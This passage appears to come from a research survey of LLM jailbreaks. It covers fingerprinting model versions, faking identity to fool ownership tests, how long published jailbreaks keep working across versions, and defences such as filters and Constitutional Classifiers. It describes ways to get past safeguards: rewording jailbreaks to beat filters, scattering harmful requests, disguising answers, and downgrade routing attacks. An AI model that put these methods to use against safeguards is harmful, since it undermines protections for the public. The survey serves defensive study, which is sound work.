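Imitation worked well within a model family but hardly at all between families. Tuning didn't make the models much more capable. Gemma 2B scored 37.9% on a standard multiple-choice exam before tuning and 38.1% after, while the real 7B model scored 58.7%.

However, against a test that identifies models from their answers to everyday questions, GhostPrint succeeded 95% to 97% of the time between families and only 59% to 71% within them. It succeeded least often against a third test, which compares the statistical distribution of two models' answers, with rates of 7% to 60% across all the pairs. Using several different tests would therefore make fraud harder, although Zhang and colleagues were also able to train one model against all three with fairly little loss.

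They give a mathematical reason why a small add-on can be enough. For a single layer of the model, the average squared error of the best imitation is at most

‖*R*‖² × (*λ*<sub>*r*+1</sub> + *λ*<sub>*r*+2</sub> + … + *λ*<sub>*d*</sub>).

Here *R* is the difference between the two models' parameters in that layer, ‖*R*‖ measures its size, and *r* is the size of the add-on. The *λ*s measure how much the identification questions vary in each direction, ordered from most to least. If the questions vary in *r* or fewer directions, the remaining *λ*s are all zero and the imitation can be perfect. The weak model can therefore easily pass as the strong one on a test with a few similar questions, even though it can't match the strong model in general. The result covers one layer in isolation, so it explains the experiments but doesn't guarantee their outcomes.

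The dishonest provider also had a large advantage because he knew how the tests worked and what kinds of question they used. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), which tested a method for proving that one model is a copy of another, suggests that such knowledge matters a great deal. Someone who knew the exact questions and expected answers could hide the copy completely, but someone who knew only the general method almost always failed. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) found four common weaknesses in such ownership tests, and notes that some use gibberish, which a provider can easily recognise and filter out.

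An attacker who relied on LLMmap would do badly against a successful imitation. In the three within-family tests, LLMmap could have identified the weak model at most 5% to 24% of the time, depending on the test. With the invented success rates, identification would change the attacker's chances by between −1 and +2.8 points. The attacker might lose less in practice, because these models imitated close relatives, and an attack prepared on the larger model may also work on the smaller one. An attacker who wrote his own questions would also be harder to fool.

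### Services that use several models

LLMmap and AdaptPrint both assume that the same model answers every question during identification. But many services send different requests to different models, as Claude Fable 5 does with some sensitive ones. A fingerprint based on harmless questions would then correctly identify the model that answers them, but the jailbreak would go to a different model.

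Zhang and colleagues tested a simple version of this as an alternative to GhostPrint. The dishonest provider trained a filter to spot likely identification questions, sent those to the real strong model, and sent everything else to the weak one. This fooled LLMmap 35% to 70% of the time when the two models came from the same family, but never when they came from different families. When it worked, LLMmap correctly identified the model that had answered its questions, but the weak model handled nearly everything a customer would use the service for.

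If the service sends a share *ρ* of harmful requests to another model, the probability in the earlier calculation that the attack reaches the version it was made for falls from *a* to *a*(1 − *ρ*). With an accuracy of 81% and half of harmful requests going elsewhere, the gain falls from 14.2 points to 6.1. It reaches zero when *ρ* is about 88%. If the service sends every request on the attacker's subject to the other model, the generic attack would have done two points better.

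This assumes that the tailored attack does as badly on the second model as on any other wrong version. If the second model is closely related to the first, the attack may still work. If the second model has weaker defenses, the attack may even work better than expected, but not because the attacker identified the first model.

### Identifying the model behind an attack

Defenders can apply the same techniques, because attackers increasingly use language models to carry out attacks. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tried to identify these models from the target's side. This is harder than using LLMmap because defenders can't question the attacking model. They see only the requests and commands that reach their systems.

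The team built honeypots, decoy systems meant to attract attackers with fake credentials or similar bait. To get the bait, the attacking agent had to enter seemingly routine information, such as the name of its model or a written reason for a change. A classifier then compared short sequences of letters in the agent's writing with those in samples from known models.

The names the agents gave were enough on their own to identify the model correctly in 89% of the runs. The team ignored a list of names that models often give falsely and took the first valid name that remained. They did this because the agent gave at least one false name in nearly a third of the runs, usually that of an older model. Thirteen of the 15 models claimed at some point to be a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that is no longer available.

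For the two honeypots that also collected writing, the combined method identified the model 90% to 92% of the time. This held when the agent's type of task or surrounding software wasn't in the classifier's training data. But most of the accuracy came from the names. Writing alone identified the right model only about half the time, and as little as 36% of the time on unfamiliar tasks.

This is a problem if attackers tell their agents to lie. When the team told six models to give a particular false name, the accuracy of the stated names fell from 95% to 8%. The writing classifier's accuracy fell only from 81% to 77%. These figures are much higher than in the main test, perhaps because this test used only six models and one familiar task, so 77% is probably optimistic for attackers in general.

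The combined method also fell to 8%, because it accepted any valid name. Accepting a name only if the database had writing samples from that model raised the figure to 79%. However, none of the false names in the test belonged to a model in the database. An attacker who chose the name of a well-known model in the database would get past this check.

The team has started putting its honeypots on the internet and has recorded a few real attack attempts. One of the agents was apparently DeepSeek-V4.1, which wasn't among the 15 models in the study. Only the attacker can confirm this, and the lying test shows that an attacker could easily fake a model's identity.

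A defender who knows which model an attacker is using could in principle look up that model's weaknesses and exploit them. *Say Shibboleth* tests only identification, so it doesn't show that this works. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues cite earlier systems that counterattack, including Mantis, which can lead an attacking agent to compromise its own operator's computer. But they describe such systems as a form of hacking back, which they don't consider generally applicable.

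One of their experiments also suggests that a generic counterattack wouldn't achieve much. They hid a well-known published prompt injection in a honeypot to make the agent report which model it was. The injection never obtained the true name in 30 runs, while the ordinary-looking form obtained it in 14 of 15. The agents recognised the injection as an attack, and many concluded that they were in a trap. If the attacker's model is open-weight, a defender could try to prepare a better injection on a local copy, as in the LLMmap demonstration, but the study didn't test this.

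## Deployed systems: how long published jailbreaks last and who reuses them

In most experiments so far, researchers tested a fixed model. A company can change a live service at any time, so a published jailbreak may stop working before somebody else tries it. To measure how long jailbreaks last, researchers have to send the same ones to the same service repeatedly, and few have done so. There is even less evidence about how often real attackers reuse published jailbreaks.

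### The same jailbreaks on later versions

The best repeated tests are from 2023 and early 2024, and the models in them are long out of date. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. They combined 100 questions that the models weren't supposed to answer with the jailbreak that had the most votes on JailbreakChat, a website where people shared and rated jailbreaks. They labelled all the responses by hand.

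In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested many more jailbreaks on three versions of GPT-3.5, dated March 1, June 13 and November 6. They used 55 prompts from the eleven largest groups of similar jailbreaks they found online, and 129 from smaller groups. The table shows how often the models answered in each study.

| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
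| Chen and colleagues: top-voted jailbreak on GPT-4 | 78% | 31% | not tested |
| Chen and colleagues: same jailbreak on GPT-3.5 | 100% | 96% | not tested |
| Shen and colleagues: 55 widely shared jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 | 68.5% | 67.1% | 10.3% |
| Shen and colleagues: the most effective of the 55 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 47.7% |
| Shen and colleagues: 129 less widely shared jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 | 64.4% | 61.4% | 16.2% |
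| Shen and colleagues: plain questions to GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 41.3% | 41.6% |

The first two rows show that knowing the model could matter a good deal. The top-voted jailbreak was three times as likely to get an answer from the June version of GPT-3.5 as from the June version of GPT-4, although ChatGPT used both models. With only 100 questions, the small drop on GPT-3.5 could be chance, but the drop on GPT-4 is much too large for that.

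The 55 widely shared jailbreaks didn't wear out gradually. If they had lost strength at a steady rate between March and November, their average success rate after *t* days would have been

68.5% × (10.3 / 68.5)<sup>*t*/250</sup>,

which halves about every three months and gives 31% for the June version. The actual figure was 67.1%. The jailbreaks worked almost as well in June as in March, and then most of them stopped working on a single new version. An attacker therefore couldn't have estimated a jailbreak's chances from its age alone, and would have needed to know which side of the November change his target was on.

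On the November version, 39 of the 55 jailbreaks succeeded less than 10% of the time. The model even refused to add one and one when the question came inside one of these prompts, so Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard that reacted to the jailbreaks themselves. Plain questions still got answers 41.6% of the time, four times as often as the same questions inside a jailbreak. (The plain rate is so high partly because the set included requests for legal advice and political campaigning, which the model often answered.)

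The safeguard was sensitive to wording. Automatically rewording the 55 jailbreaks raised their average success rate from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the type of rewording. The best jailbreak went from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. Fewer than ten rewordings were usually enough to beat a prompt's original rate. Three of the less widely shared jailbreaks still worked more than 80% of the time without rewording.

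An earlier study, *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023), followed a family of prompts that people kept rewriting. The newest version succeeded in all 200 attempts and the older ones did worse, which the study attributes to OpenAI blocking patterns it had learned to recognise. That is plausible, but the newer prompts may also have been better written from the start. Only testing the same prompt on two dates can separate the two explanations.

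### When a name moved to a new version

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran such a test every two weeks in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, also known as JailbreakRadar. They sent 160 forbidden questions to the models OpenAI served under the undated names for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using attacks that don't need access to a model's parameters.

On February 16, 2024, OpenAI switched the GPT-3.5 name from the June 2023 version to one from January 2024, and every attack but one became less effective. The handwritten jailbreaks and most of the attacks that disguise a question, for example by encoding or translating it, largely stopped working. Attacks that keep producing new prompts, including two adaptive ones that use another language model, remained fairly effective. The GPT-4 name pointed to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 throughout, and its results changed much less.

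The two studies together show that whether a jailbreak worked could depend on the exact model name a customer used. Customers who requested the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 by its date got the new protection at once. Those who used the undated name kept getting the June version for about 100 days after the November version's date. During that time, a note that a jailbreak "works on GPT-3.5" was right for customers using the undated name but mostly wrong for those using the November version.

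Chu and colleagues also saw small changes in success rates while a model name still pointed to the same version, and suspected that OpenAI was making minor adjustments. Chance could explain many of these changes. With 160 questions, a true success rate of 50% can easily come out eight points too high or too low. GPT-4 judged the responses, so a change in the judge could also look like a change in the model being tested.

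Comparing results from different studies doesn't solve this problem. The same jailbreak succeeded 31% of the time in the first study and 62% in this one, against nominally the same June version of GPT-4. The two teams used different questions and judges, so the weakness probably hadn't doubled.

Some jailbreaks seem to have lasted only days. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) reports that prompts that worked on Google's Gemini Pro on February 14, 2024 no longer worked on February 21, and that Gemini had also started refusing some harmless requests. The researchers thought Google had noticed the problem. However, they ran the first test through the API and the second on the public chatbot, which may have had different safeguards all along.

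### Repeated tests since 2025

Comparable tests on recent models are scarce, and the companies' terms of service may be one reason. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that offer access to their own models and found that six had terms that either restrict benchmarking or ban some competitive uses in ways that may discourage outside testing.

*To Survive, I Must Defect* (2025) describes monthly tests that one team ran from January to September 2025. Each month, the team randomly picked three of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and attacked them with its own method. The average success rate was above 86% in every month. The team tested different models each month, so the result doesn't show whether any developer fixed anything. The paper also appeared only in November, after the tests had ended, so developers had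 no published description to train against. The tests are better evidence that a new method can work on many popular models than that a published one keeps working.

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes two changes after its researchers reported an attack to the companies concerned. By June 5, 2026, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave shorter answers with less harmful detail. By June 9, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, which no longer let customers change a setting that made the attack easy. The researchers had recommended this restriction to Anthropic and hope they influenced the decision, but can't be sure.

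They expect most of Anthropic's new generation of models to resist the current form of the attack. They base this prediction on the changed setting and give no new success rates for either company's models. The prediction suggests that a new model generation can stop an old jailbreak from working for reasons that have little to do with how well the model has learned to refuse.

### Hosted, dated and downloaded versions

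How long a published jailbreak lasts depends heavily on who controls the copy of the model that an attacker is using.

If a model runs on a company's servers under an undated name, the company can quickly replace the model and keep the name. For example, DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several versions since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine companies they studied offered some dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list of which version each undated name refers to. An attacker who reads that a jailbreak worked on "deepseek-chat" therefore also needs to know when it worked.

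The two researchers measured what companies disclose, not how often they change their models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) provides more direct evidence of those changes, from more than four months of hourly checks on 189 access points run by ten providers. Each check requested a single token and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to the possible choices. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggests that the model or the way it runs has changed.

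They found 37 suspected changes at 29 access points, so about 85% of access points showed no change in this period. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 involved open-weight models that hosting companies run for customers. Open-weight models may have been more common in the sample, because the method works only on services that reveal token probabilities, and many closed services don't. Two hosts declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

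A detected change doesn't necessarily affect jailbreaks. For example, a host might run a model at lower numerical precision to save money and leave its refusals almost unchanged. But a service can become easier or harder to jailbreak with no change to the model's parameters. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached the version of Grok on the social network X. It also presents a cheaper way to detect changes, tested on 131 API endpoints. An attacker could use such a method to notice that an old jailbreak record may be out of date, but not to find out whether the jailbreak still works.

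*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) also warns that providers change models, safety policies and infrastructure behind a stable name. One of its examples is the finding by Chen and colleagues that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% in three months. The paper wrongly says this happened without a version change, when Chen and colleagues had compared two dated versions. Much of the drop came from extra formatting marks around the code, and once the researchers removed those, the newer version did better than the old one.

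Customers can often avoid such surprises by requesting a dated version, and five of the nine companies in *Silent Updates* document how to do this. The model, along with any weakness in its training, should then stay the same until the company retires it. An old jailbreak is therefore most likely to work on an old dated version that is still in service.

The filters around a dated version can still change. None of the nine companies published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one described in its safety documents. Even a test with all randomness turned off can't confirm the match, because this setting makes answers more repeatable only while the model stays the same.

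Companies can usually change a filter much faster than a model. Piet, Chow and colleagues argue in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) that retraining a leading model is so slow and expensive that its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks, whereas developers can update a separate filter with new ones every week. Anthropic, for example, had a new filter ready by June 30 against the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5, a model that was already out on June 9, three weeks earlier. The widely shared jailbreaks of 2023, by contrast, worked on two successive versions of GPT-3.5.

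How quickly a company fixes a jailbreak also depends on whether it wants to. In May 2026, The Indian Express reported that a simple way to get Claude to attack computer networks still worked weeks after LayerX, a security company, had told Anthropic about it. Blocking it might also have stopped companies from using Claude to test their own defences. LayerX's chief executive predicts that many attacks will eventually force AI companies to reconsider, though his company has an interest in that view because it sells security products.

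An update can also reopen an old weakness. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a defence may get worse after a model update or when a service adds new documents for the model to search, and recommends treating every update as a security event. The 2023 results hint at this. Between March and June, the share of plain sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered fell from 21% to 5%, while GPT-3.5's share rose from 2% to 8%. That rise is only six more answers out of 100, but the rise in jailbreak success from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is stronger evidence that newer versions aren't always safer. An attacker might therefore benefit from retrying a jailbreak that failed on the previous version.

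Once somebody has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't recall or correct that copy. A jailbreak that works on it will keep working as long as anyone has a copy and runs it with the same settings. The developer can release a better version, but that helps only the people who switch to it.

Jailbreaks matter less to someone with their own copy of the model, though, because they can remove the safety training instead. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the newspaper that doing this had been very complicated a year earlier but that people could now do it on a phone. Published jailbreaks for open-weight models are probably most useful against companies' products that run those models, where the attacker can send prompts but can't alter the model. If a company never updates its copy, an old jailbreak may keep working there long after the developer has released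 a better version.

### Who shared jailbreaks in 2023

Shen and colleagues also studied who was sharing jailbreaks. They collected 15,140 prompts, posted between December 2022 and December 2023, from Reddit, Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. Users had marked 1,405 of these (about 9%) as jailbreaks. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed closely on which were jailbreaks.

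Most of the people sharing jailbreaks seem to have been amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted one, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept posting them for more than 100 days, averaging nine jailbreaks each. The most active account posted 36 over 250 days, moving on from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as these appeared.

Most jailbreaks also had little reach. The team sorted the prompts into 131 groups with similar wording. About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts, came from about two accounts and lasted 42 days on average. The eleven larger groups each involved about 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Popularity was not a reliable sign of effectiveness. Of the 129 jailbreaks from the smaller groups, 16 worked more than 95% of the time on the March version of GPT-3.5, and an attacker who tried only the popular ones would have missed them.

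Five of the widely shared jailbreaks worked more than 95% of the time on the March 2023 versions of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. These results don't show that the oldest prompt still worked on the current version after 240 days. A long time online is often a sign that nobody has fixed the weakness, but a prompt can also stay online long after it stops working.

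Some evidence suggests that people changed their jailbreaks when OpenAI changed its models. The average jailbreak was longest in June, September and November 2023, and OpenAI released updates in all three months. The original "Do Anything Now" group of prompts, which told ChatGPT to play a character without rules, stopped spreading in October, and Shen and colleagues suggest that patches were the reason. But in their own tests, jailbreak success didn't drop sharply until the November version, so either the chatbot had changed before then or people had moved on to newer prompts.

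FlowGPT, one of the websites, required users to choose a model when they uploaded a prompt, so its labels give some idea of how precisely people identified their targets. About 90% of the jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5 and under 3% for GPT-4. The study reports these labels by model family, not by dated release. The family name was probably precise enough in the summer of 2023, when the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 were almost equally vulnerable, but it was a poor guide to vulnerability by the end of the year.

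Some users tried to make their jailbreaks last by asking others not to post them publicly, because companies might notice. One group of these prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit. The jailbreaks most likely to appear in a public collection may therefore also be the most likely to get blocked.

Piet and colleagues used some of the same material to study how quickly the public supply of jailbreaks changes. They trained a filter on jailbreaks from one month of 2023 and tested it on those from the rest of the year. The filter missed 0.2% at first and 5.5% nine months later, so most jailbreaks at the end of the year were still similar enough to the early ones for it to catch them.

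The real supply of jailbreaks may have changed faster than this. Piet and colleagues had no record of how often people used each jailbreak, so they drew part of their sample from JailbreakChat in proportion to each prompt's net votes. Votes add up over time, so a once-popular jailbreak could keep a high score after it stopped working unless people changed their votes. The study also left out jailbreaks written by software or for a single request, and assumed that attackers weren't trying to get past the filter. Under these conditions, a company could block most reuse of well-known jailbreaks with a filter it rarely updated.

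### Criminal services and detected attacks

The market for illicit AI services offers better evidence of criminal reuse than jailbreak sharing does, because many people who share jailbreaks may just be curious. *From Models to Services* (2026) cites an earlier study, known as Malla, that found 212 malicious services for sale on underground markets. These services either used jailbreak prompts to misuse commercial models or ran on uncensored models, which don't need a jailbreak.

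Customers of such a service don't need to know which model it uses or how its jailbreak works. The operator needs to know both and can replace a jailbreak when it fails, so the service may outlast any particular prompt. The operator can also avoid needing a jailbreak by choosing an uncensored model, though it may be less capable. The figure of 212 doesn't separate the two kinds of service, so we can't tell from it how much of this trade depends on jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues saw a milder form of the same arrangement in late 2023, when website users began to package a jailbreak with a model for others to use.

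AI companies' monitoring of their own services is the other main source. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic found that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. This is strong evidence that serious attackers misuse commercial models. But the newspaper doesn't connect the case to a published jailbreak, so it isn't evidence that such attackers look up the weaknesses of a particular version.

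Cases like this can give a distorted picture because companies report only what they detect. Suppose that 50 attackers reuse published jailbreaks and another 50 write their own. If a company catches 40% of the first group, because it knows the wording, and 10% of the second, it will find 20 from the first group and five from the second. Reuse will account for 80% of the detected cases, although only half of the attackers did it. Even a complete list of detected cases therefore wouldn't show how common reuse is. Security experts also told the newspaper that monitoring is difficult because there is so much activity to check and companies don't want to ban legitimate users.

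Failed attempts are also hard to count. A company might report that one group got harmful code out of its model without knowing that a hundred others tried the same jailbreak and gave up. And a refusal doesn't always mean the attack failed, because the attacker may have switched to another company's model or downloaded one.

Private jailbreaks are harder still to study. The newspaper reports that some people who discover a jailbreak keep it to themselves so that companies can't fix it before they have used it. Others claim to have an unpublished jailbreak, but nobody else can check the claim or measure how well the jailbreak works. MirTesen, a Russian-language site, reports second-hand that official testers at Britain's AI Security Institute also found new universal jailbreaks, which got a model to discover flaws in other people's software and exploit them without help. The site doesn't name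 the model, so its report is of little use for judging any particular version.

Even a well-documented case of reuse would rarely show whether knowing the exact version helped the attacker. An investigator might find a published jailbreak in the attacker's messages and confirm that it worked, but would also need to know how well the attacker would have done without knowing the version. With the top-voted jailbreak of 2023, for example, knowing whether the target was GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 mattered much less in March than in June.

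## Defences: patching, hiding the version and controlling disclosure

A company whose model version has known weaknesses can try to hide which version it runs, fix the weaknesses, or keep the details from becoming public. Each could reduce what an attacker gains by knowing the version. But a defence can also make every attack harder without reducing that gain.

### Hiding the version

An attacker who can fingerprint a model can identify it even if the product doesn't name it. Pasquini and colleagues tested whether an application could defend itself against LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that identified the right version about 95% of the time without this defence. The application checked its model's answers for the two kinds that help LLMmap most: answers that mention the model or its maker, and refusals in stock phrases. It replaced each one with either a fixed sentence declining to answer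 or an answer from another model, picked at random.

Both replacements cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. The random model worked better because it gave LLMmap misleading evidence instead of none. If, as before, a tailored attack succeeds 30% of the time on the right version and 10% on a wrong one, cutting LLMmap's accuracy from 95% to under 48% lowers the attacker's chance of success from 29% to under 20%.

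When Pasquini and colleagues replaced the questions that triggered the defence with other kinds, LLMmap did about as well as it had with no defence. They also tried sets of 30 ordinary requests, such as rewriting a sentence or finding synonyms, picked at random from a public collection. Each request revealed less than one of LLMmap's own questions did, but with enough of them accuracy reached about 90%. An application can't refuse such requests without becoming useless to its customers.

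Even the partial defence would inconvenience legitimate users, because a chatbot built on a Google model could no longer mention Google in a normal answer. The random replacement could do more harm, because it may discard the model's correct refusal of a dangerous request and pass the request to a model that answers it.

Operating systems are easier to disguise than language models because they can be identified by incidental details, such as the order of fields in a network message, which vendors could standardise without changing what the system does. A language model can be identified by its answers, which are what customers pay for, so Pasquini and colleagues doubt that any practical defence can fully hide a model and keep it useful. Marks that a developer plants in a model to prove ownership are easier to hide because they aren't part of its normal behaviour. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints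 Adversarially Robust?* reports that a dishonest host could suppress most of them with little loss of usefulness.

### Whether secrecy is worth anything

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography, a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. One reason is that a leaked key is quicker to replace than the whole system. A model version is more like the system than the key, so a company that relies on hiding it has no quick remedy once an attacker identifies it. The company may also have put off fixing weaknesses while the version was hidden.

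Keeping the version secret can delay an attacker and force him to send more messages, but this gives the company more chances to notice him only if the extra messages look suspicious. He could become harder to catch if he switches from a few odd questions to many ordinary ones. If a monitoring system has a 2% chance of noticing each of LLMmap's eight odd questions, it has a 15% chance of noticing at least one. If he instead asks 30 ordinary questions, each with a 0.1% chance of being noticed, the total chance is 3%.

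Secrecy probably helps more once the attacker starts sending jailbreaks, which are easier to notice. With the success rates from the earlier example, an attacker who has tried to identify the model needs four or five attempts on average, while one using a generic attack needs about eight. A company that closes accounts after a few suspicious prompts may therefore stop the attacker using the generic attack but miss the one who tried to identify the model.

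It makes some sense for a company not to advertise its model version, because this has little downside, although customers who don't know the version can't look up how it did in safety tests. Altering the model's answers to hide the version is much harder to justify.

### Learning from one example

A company can patch a jailbreak by training the model to refuse known attacks, which is slow, or by updating a separate filter. Training meant to resist attacks in general hasn't always worked for long. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) notes that people publicly broke one of the leading methods within hours of its release.

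They instead tested how quickly a defence could learn from a few examples of a new jailbreak. They used six published kinds of attack on GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind a filter that read incoming prompts. For each kind of attack, another language model used the observed examples to write about 1,000 imitations aimed at different harmful requests. They built five defences from these imitations and harmless prompts.

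The best defence retrained the filter using one example of each kind of attack. This reduced the success rate by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for variants the filter hadn't seen, such as the same trick with a different code. The filter therefore largely blocked the type of attack, not just the published wording.

Another defence used a language model to write text patterns that matched the observed attacks, much like a list of banned phrases. It cut the success of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold but did considerably worse on the variants. The imitations also made the filter more effective. Across both tests, attacks succeeded about 1.3% of the time when the team used all the imitations, and about 12% when it retrained the filter on only the original examples.

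The retrained filter blocked hardly any additional harmless prompts. But the harmless prompts used for testing came from the same public collection as those used for training, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the result. A company whose customers write unusual prompts might see more false refusals.

The variants also came from a prepared test set, not from people trying to beat the updated filter. Peng and colleagues expect that an attacker who knew how the defence worked might get around it. The approach also requires the company to notice the first successful attack, and it comes too late if a single answer can cause serious harm.

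Such a filter reduces how much knowing the version helps an attacker on a single attempt. In the earlier example, identifying the model first raised the attacker's chance of success from 12% to 26.2%. If a filter stops 93.6% of both the generic and the tailored attacks, the two rates fall to 0.8% and 1.7%, so identification adds only 0.9 percentage points to the chance of success, instead of 14.2.

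After 30 attempts, however, the attacker who tried to identify the model has a 39% chance of at least one success and the other has a 21% chance, a gap of 18 points. (The 39% allows for a 19% chance that the first attacker got the version wrong and used the wrong attack every time.) Without the filter, the same calculation gives 99.2% and 97.8%, a gap of 1.4 points, because both would almost certainly have succeeded by then. The filter leaves both attackers much worse off but makes knowing the version more valuable to a persistent one. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. In practice, a filter will often give the same verdict on the same prompt, so an attacker would have to keep varying his prompts.

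### Constitutional Classifiers

Rapid response starts from an observed jailbreak, whereas Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from the subject the company wants to restrict help with. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For example, it permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote training examples for each item, and the team translated and paraphrased them and combined them with known jailbreaks.

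They used the examples to train two filters. One checks the prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. To cover another subject, the company can rewrite the list and generate new examples.

The team first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to try to jailbreak it, of whom about 183 were active. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team also told participants how the system was designed, which made this a fairly good test of whether the defence depended on secrecy. It left some design details out of the published paper for security.

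The team estimates that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. Some well-known published jailbreaks that work on models without these filters did not appear in the successful reports. One report looked like a complete success at first because a programming mistake let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged an answer.

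The prototype was also far too strict to sell, as it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. A later version, which covered chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In an automated test, the model blocked 14% of jailbreak attempts without the filters and over 95% with them. The team had kept the techniques and disguises used in these attempts out of the training data, so the filters were blocking more than known wordings. But human testers spent their thousands of hours on the strict prototype, not the later version.

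*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing exposed two gaps. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a harmful request through harmless material. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to a filter that couldn't see the prompt. Attacks of this kind also made the model less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. A jailbreak that gets past the filter may therefore produce poor answers, though how poor depends on the jailbreak.

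The team's new filter reads the prompt and the answer together. To reduce computation, a simpler first check screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger filter. In the final system, the first check is a probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the protected model already calculates while writing its answer.

The table compares the systems. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got a system to answer at least six of eight weapons questions with half the detail an unprotected model gives.

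| Filter | Computing cost, relative to the older filters | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters for prompt and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a stronger filter | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

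If the older filters still added about 24% to the cost of running a model, the final system would add less than 1%. The fall in false refusals is probably smaller than Cunningham and colleagues' comparison suggests. They compare their rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but their own copy of the older filters refused only 0.073%.

The improvement in security is less certain because the testers found so few serious jailbreaks. At the older filters' rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The questions, payments and protected models also changed between some tests.

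No participant found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions on either of the last two systems at that level of detail. However, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Failing to find one in a bounty programme is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

### One filter in front of many models

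Cunningham and colleagues compared filters that protected different Claude models. They considered this reasonable because the 2025 paper suggested that the filter affects the whole system's security more than the model does. If they are right, an attacker facing such a filter gains more from knowing which filter is running than from knowing the model version.

If a company puts the same filter in front of five model versions, a jailbreak that gets past it may work on all five, unless the models themselves refuse. The company can also fix all five by updating that one filter. Using five separate filters would make more work for both the attacker and the company.

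Cunningham and colleagues offer a possible compromise. The mistakes of their probe and their stronger filter were less similar than those of two ordinary filters of different sizes, and combining the probe and filter let fewer attacks through than using either alone. The probe reads the internal activations of the model it protects, so each version needs its own probe. A jailbreak that defeats both checks on one version might therefore fail on another, although the tests didn't measure this.

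AI services with different filters can still share weaknesses. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight services, each from a different company, that were vulnerable to the same jailbreak with almost no change in wording. A second jailbreak worked on seven of them. An attacker with either jailbreak had little need to know which company made the model, let alone which version it was.

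### Changing or mixing models

A company could also switch models often, or send each request to one of several models at random, so that an attacker's results on one model are less useful for predicting the next reply. In the example with success rates of 30% and 10%, an attack made for one of three equally likely models would succeed about 17% of the time instead of 30%.

Rotating between models would work only if the models differed a good deal. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the strongest jailbreak prompts kept about 93% of their effect on a model from a new training run with the same data. Rotating between such models would lower the success rate of an attacker with a good list of prompts by only about 7%. The reduction would be larger for an attacker who relied on a particular combination of template and request.

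Mixing models can also help an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose a request never works on model A but works half the time on model B. If a company that used only A starts sending half of its traffic to B, each attempt goes from no chance of success to a 25% chance, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 94%. The attacker doesn't need to know which model gave the answer. The risk added by a weaker model can therefore outweigh the benefit of keeping attackers unsure which model they are using.

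If a service chooses models by the content of a request, an attacker may also be able to influence the choice. TechNadu's *ChatGPT-5 Downgrade Attack Using Simple Text Commands Exposes Critical AI Security Bypass* reports a claim that simple phrases could get ChatGPT to pass a request to a weaker model. Red Hot Cyber's *Critical Downgrade Bug in Chat-GPT Leads to Jailbreak of Model* (2025) attributes the claim to Adversa AI, a security company.

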